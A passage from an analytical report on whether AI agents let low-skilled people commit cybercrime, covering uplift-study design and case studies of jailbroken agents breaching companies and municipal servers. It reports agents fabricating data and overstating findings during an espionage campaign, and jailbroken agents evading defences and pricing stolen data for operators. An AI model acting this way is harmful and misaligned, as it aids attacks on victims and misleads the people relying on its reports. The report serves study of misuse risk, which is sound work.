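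Zhang's results are less obvious evidence against this view. If a novice is less reliable than the agent, he can improve his chances by leaving more of the work to it. Studies in which novices carry out every step would then underestimate what they could achieve with an agent, and the figures for 2025 chatbots would be too reassuring. This is also the best argument that the limit has largely gone, and RAND's follow-up is a dramatic example of it.

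However, doing less can only raise a novice's success rate to the agent's own. On the molecular biology test, a novice who accepted every answer would have been wrong about half of the time, without knowing which answers were wrong. Someone who needed ten such answers in a row to be right would almost never get them. The argument for doing less works only where the agent's success rate is already high, or where the novice can recognize a bad result and ask for another.

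The third view, that everything depends on visible failure and easy retries, explains the difference between RAND's exercises and the laboratory well. It is less able to explain the DNA task, where feedback came within a day. Novices could retry freely, but retries were slow and the AI kept giving wrong sequences, so each new attempt may have been little more likely to succeed than the last.

### The missing experiment

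No published study has given complete novices and experts the same agent for a range of tasks where success isn't obvious, then measured how often each group ended up with correct work. Without such a study, nobody can say how large the checking gap is.

Most trials weren't designed to measure how an operator's skill affects the results. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of AI's effect on human performance. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials that compared people who had AI with people who did not. That design is right for measuring uplift, but it varies access to AI and not the operator's skill. The same is true of the biological trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), such as a 2024 comparison of teams with AI and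 the web against teams with the web alone. Three of the studies in the interviews will probably never be published because of security or commercial concerns, so an experiment that varied skill might exist but be unpublished.

Studies that observe novices with agents tend to be small or to involve people who are not quite novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one skilled IT professional, new to security competitions, who used a hacking agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made computer science students more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of their work.

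Ma and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison of experts and novices. Both groups used the same agent on the same data analysis, where the agent's usual approach had a hidden flaw. The experts did slightly better, but they would have done worse than the novices if one more of their six models had been flawed. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the flaw were both data scientists, which suggests, but does not establish, that expertise helped.

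People in this study had errors to catch and almost no correct work to spoil, the opposite of the molecular biology test, but they still caught very few of the errors. The experts' care also meant that fewer of them finished. Only two of the eight produced a complete analysis that ran from start to finish in the 30 minutes, compared with six of the twelve novices, so the novices would have come out ahead if completion had been the measure.

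Asking people how they check AI output would not fill the gap. Seven of Ma's twelve novices were less involved in the work than they had said they usually were. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists, found that methods of checking AI-written code varied little with programming experience. About 53% of the accounts mentioned running the code, and only 3% mentioned automated tests. But even when both run the code and look at the output, a novice may miss an absurd result that an expert would notice.

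#### What it would take

Measuring the gap directly would require more people as agents got better. In the earlier example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time leaves a 21-point gap between the programmer and the potter. If each person did one job, a trial would need about 65 programmers and 65 novices for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, it would need more than 700 people in each group.

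Planting the failures would be cheaper. Researchers could give both groups a mixture of sound and faulty work by the same agent, with its usual confident report, and record which pieces each group rejected and which it repaired. That would measure d, r and b separately, letting the researchers calculate the gap for an agent of any reliability. Dissanayake and colleagues did something similar with short programs, but not with complete novices.

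A study's results would depend heavily on which faults it planted. In an exercise without AI, 70% of Ma's participants caught a mistake that was plain from the text of a report, but none caught an explanation that didn't match the figures beside it. Planting only obvious mistakes would make most people look competent, while a study that used only mismatches like this one would make experts and novices look alike.

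Such trials are slow to organise. A co-author of the Active Site trial wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading AI models came out while it was running. The co-author wants trials about every six months and notes that adding another model to an existing trial costs little, but experts are harder to recruit than novices.

Planting failures would also produce results that stay useful for longer than a count of how many novices succeeded with a particular chatbot, because people's ability to spot a given kind of mistake changes more slowly than AI models do. The results would go out of date when agents stopped making those mistakes and began to make others.

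## What recorded misuse by low-skilled operators shows

Some criminals leave detailed records of their work with AI agents on servers that investigators later search. The records can include the operator's orders and the agent's steps and reports. They sometimes show what the agent got wrong and whether the operator noticed, but they show much less about what the crime earned.

### Spies who had to check

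The clearest account of criminals checking an agent's work involves experts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the 2025 spying campaign that Irregular discussed, in which a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

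Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have logins that did not work, and it reported critical discoveries that turned out to be public information. A novice could catch the bad logins by trying them, but the supposed discoveries are harder to catch because the operator has to know what is already public. A novice spy without that knowledge might have passed the information on to his superiors as a discovery.

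In Anthropic's two worked examples, people in the group spent between 2 and 20 minutes reviewing one to six hours of Claude's work. A novice could spend as long on the review but would not know what to look for.

Like Irregular, Anthropic considers the false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it does not say how many the group missed or whether they caused any attack to fail. It also warns that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale, but does not explain who would check the AI's claims for them.

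### Fourteen companies and no sign of money

In June 2026, OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described a much less skilled intruder who had been running coding agents on someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, copied the intruder's files and gave them to the researchers, who found more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

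The attacker's orders were often as vague as "recon this", and Claude worked out the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He also used copies of agents stolen from other people, who presumably paid for them, so he probably lost little more than time when an attempt failed.

For each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report that included an estimate of what the stolen data was worth. In one session, it ranked the victims by projected dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine".

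The intruder could see whether any files had arrived, but he could not check the dollar estimates so directly. How much anyone will pay for stolen data depends on whether it is current, whether someone else has already leaked it, and whether the victim would rather pay than see it published. An experienced data thief could compare the estimates with past sales. Someone who needed an agent to suggest how to make money from the data probably could not, and might learn that an estimate was wrong only when nobody paid.

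The ranking could still have been useful even if every estimate was ten times too high, because the most valuable victim would be at the top of the list. But he might have wasted his time on data that nobody wanted if the order was wrong.

Help Net Security reports no confirmation in the logs that he made any money. This is weak evidence that he failed, because he could have sold the data by private message or after the owner copied the files. But agents may be worse at making money from stolen data than at stealing it. ZeroFox, a security company, considers the output of autonomous agents unreliable and likely to lead to extortion demands that don't work. The theft harmed the 14 companies whether or not he profited.

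Nothing warned the intruder when he made his worst mistake. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name and education history, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. The agent stored those conversations on the server with everything else, and the researchers now believe they know roughly who he is. A more skilled criminal would probably have realised that the agent was keeping a record.

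### A mailer who knew his business

The bulk mailer in the logs Cisco Talos studied knew more about his crime than about computers. He planned to email tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. He left the programming to an AI, sometimes with orders as short as "u do it".

The system he got had many faults. Email authentication, which lets a provider confirm that a message comes from the domain it names, failed throughout the recorded period. Google's daily figures showed that 0.0% of his messages passed, and Gmail began to limit how many it would accept. The system's own statistics were also unreliable, with one report showing that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered.

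The mailer found a perfect delivery rate suspicious, presumably because he knew that old mailing lists are full of dead addresses, and told the AI to find the fault. He did not need to read code to do this, but a complete novice might have been pleased with the result. Cisco Talos rates the mailer as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator but only a novice-to-intermediate programmer.

But spotting errors did not get him a working system. The AI spent much of the five recorded sessions repairing problems its own earlier changes had caused, and at one point he asked it to reconstruct who had changed what and when. His knowledge of email helped him recognise failures (d) much more than it helped him get them fixed (r).

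Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent succeeds 60% of the time and its operator recognises 80% of its failures. If the agent can fix only one in four of the recognised failures, instead of three in four, the operator gets a working result 68% of the time. That is far below the programmer's 84% and not much better than the potter's 63%.

#### Other operators in the same logs

One man with little understanding of programming had an AI build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. He could easily see that the hijacked devices he wanted to use were not connecting properly, but getting this fixed was harder because the AI had begun to object to the project. Each fault forced him to ask for more help, which gave the AI another chance to refuse. An unreliable agent may therefore make safeguards more effective, although in this case the AI had already delivered the basic tool.

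Another operator stole passwords and access keys with software that mislabelled security flaws and had features that, according to Cisco Talos, "do not behave as advertised". None of his conversations with the AI survived, so nobody can tell whether he noticed these faults. His list contained 9,180 targets, and the recovered files came from 54 of them, or about one in 170. The faults may have prevented him from breaching many more, but most of the targets may never have been vulnerable.

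In his standing instructions, he told the AI to test the credentials it collected and record which ones were invalid. This external check would have caught the logins that Claude claimed to have during the espionage campaign but that did not work. An operator has to think of such a check only once, and the agent can then apply it thousands of times. The check would not have revealed that his software had overlooked a vulnerable target.

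A third person seemed to be hoping for the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. He could tell the results were disappointing, but his guidance amounted to telling the AI to "be creative" and try harder. Even if the AI had produced something that impressed him, he would still have needed to convince the company. Cisco Talos expects such reports to have little value and their senders to need an agent's help to answer follow-up questions. Novices are at a disadvantage when an expert inspects the work they submit, because the expert can reject results they believed.

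The agents in these logs sometimes reported their failures. One tried to take over a video-streaming server, failed, and recorded that it had failed.

### Twenty thousand targets for $27

In November 2026, the security company SOCRadar described a nine-day campaign by an operator it calls BabidiGhost. He could not find his own output files, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of SOCRadar's findings, *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026). Even so, he stole an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of municipal files.

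The hacker in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) typed 1,801 orders in plain, misspelled French. One was "Make me 13 files of 1,000 full records with IBAN, nice and tidy." (An IBAN is a bank account number.) He could count the files and see whether they looked tidy. It would have been harder to tell whether every record was accurate, but a few bad ones in 13,000 would hardly matter to someone selling them in bulk.

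The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets. SOCRadar studied 14 of them closely and found that the agent had fully breached two and partly breached three. Four resisted, and the agent only scouted the other five. One cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts. The operator needed no expertise to recognise these failures, because the agent did not get in. They also seem to have made very little work for the operator, since Faisal reports that when a defence blocked the agent, it rewrote its tools and changed tactics without being told to.

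ThreatRoundup lists failed break-ins but no false claims of success by the agent. There may have been none, or the investigators may have had no reason to look for them. A company investigating a theft mainly needs to know what the thief took, and a false report from the agent that wasted the thief's time would matter only to the thief.

#### A second server

A week later, SOCRadar published its analysis of a second server, which showed a much larger operation. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) reports that in four weeks the agent targeted 19,979 servers running the same business software and took over 1,093 of them, or about 5.5%. The recorded bill for the AI model was about $27, which, if complete, comes to less than three cents per captured server.

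With a 5.5% success rate, someone who needs to get into one particular server will very likely fail, but someone who will accept any victim has about a 94% chance of at least one success after trying 50 servers picked at random.

Trying the same server 50 times would probably have worked much less well than trying different servers. The attack depended on known flaws that only some owners had fixed. Another attempt on a repaired server would usually have failed in the same way, but a different server offered an independent chance of success.

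One success can also matter much more than the rest. The operator got into a poorly secured server at a company that supplied software to local authorities and obtained personal data on 1.2 million people in Flanders, including national register numbers and bank account numbers. The first count covered 82 municipalities, but three days later the security company Secutec estimated that more than 120 were affected, according to The Brussels Times' *Over 100 Belgian municipalities now exposed to cyberattack* (2026). The attacker put the data up for sale. Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity considers it the biggest cyberattack in Flanders, according to The Brussels Times' *Biggest cyberattack in Flanders yet* (2026).

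#### How much was the novice's own work?

BabidiGhost had help from experts, though perhaps only indirectly. His agent came from a set of tools that SOCRadar had previously linked to a more skilled group. That group's experience may have shaped how the agent worked. If so, his case is a better example of what an unskilled person can do with methods packaged by experts than of what a novice can do with an ordinary agent.

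It is also unclear how much of this he could have done without AI. ThreatRoundup notes that ready-made code for attacking the insurer's software was already public, and low-skilled people could have used such code without AI. But he could not find his own files, so he might have struggled to run the code alone, and even more to sort what he stole.

A more capable operator can take over by hand when an agent fails, which BabidiGhost apparently could not do. Deepwatch, another security company, describes a campaign in which the operator did this after the agent repeatedly ran into login barriers. This suggests that skill matters most on well-defended targets, where the agent gets stuck. BabidiGhost could skip those targets and let the agent work through the rest of the list.

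### Which way the evidence leans

Most of these cases came to light because the operator made a mistake. BabidiGhost left his files open to the internet, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says that the hackers in the Talos study exposed their records by accident. In much the same way, the security company Trend Micro obtained conversations between an agent and someone attacking Latin American governments. Criminals who protect their records are missing from this evidence. They may also check an agent's work more carefully, so the known cases probably make criminals who use AI look less competent than they are.

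Unrecorded failures bias the evidence in the opposite direction. Someone who asks an agent to rob a bank, gets nowhere and gives up has no victims, so nobody investigates. Suppose that 1,000 novices try and 20 succeed. If investigators recover logs from half of the successes but only 1% of the failures, they will have about ten of each. The success rate in those logs will be about 50%, although the true rate is 2%.

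Even with this bias, one well-documented theft is enough to show that an operator with little skill can do serious damage. But the bias can badly distort estimates of how often novices succeed, so collecting more such cases wouldn't show how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

The records are also incomplete, and this tends to make the known operators look less successful. The first server SOCRadar found suggested a nine-day campaign against about 50 targets, but the second added more than a thousand captured machines. OALABS might likewise have found the missing money if it had found another of its intruder's servers.

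Investigators may also mistake laziness for ignorance. A skilled hacker might type "recon this" because the agent needs no more than that. Counting such people as novices would exaggerate what real novices can do. There is stronger evidence that an operator is a novice when he asks basic questions or can't find his own files, though he may still know more about crime than about computers, as the bulk mailer did.

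Security companies have a commercial reason to make the threat look large. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) appears on a website that also sells monitoring services. In Ancsy's *Több mint egymillió belga állampolgár személyes adatait lopta el egy amatőr hekker* (2026), a SOCRadar employee says that an attack of this kind used to take years of experience but now takes only an unrestricted AI model and a few carelessly worded sentences. This account omits that the attack also relied on experts' tools and on servers whose owners had failed to fix them. SOCRadar's interest in selling protection is a better reason to doubt such conclusions than to doubt the theft, which Belgium's cybersecurity centre is also investigating.

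Some security companies reach less alarming conclusions, which deserve a little more weight because they are less useful for selling protection. Trend Micro found the exposed files of a man who had used AI to run an influence operation and break into websites. He had cracked 29 administrator accounts, infiltrated one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro concluded that AI lets people run larger operations but does not guarantee large-scale success.

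AI companies can find cases of misuse without waiting for criminals to expose their logs. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes individuals who each attacked several victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It says investigators can no longer reliably infer who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it looks. This supports the view that agents replace a good deal of skilled labour, but the findings do not distinguish experts who used agents to do more work from novices who used them to do work that normally requires an expert.

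Anthropic's method will also tend to overstate success, because the company is more likely to notice someone who attacks many victims over several weeks than someone who tries once and fails. The company also has a reason to publicise the misuse it catches, because this shows that its monitoring works, and to say less about what it missed.

Attacks are reported after a delay, so the reports make agents look weaker than they are now. OALABS notes that the intruder it describes used models at least a generation behind the best available.

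The known cases come from crimes that people can commit mostly on a computer, where an agent automatically records its work. A novice who follows an AI's bad advice in a laboratory and throws away the result leaves no comparable log. The records therefore provide very little evidence about the crimes where an agent's hidden errors would protect people most.
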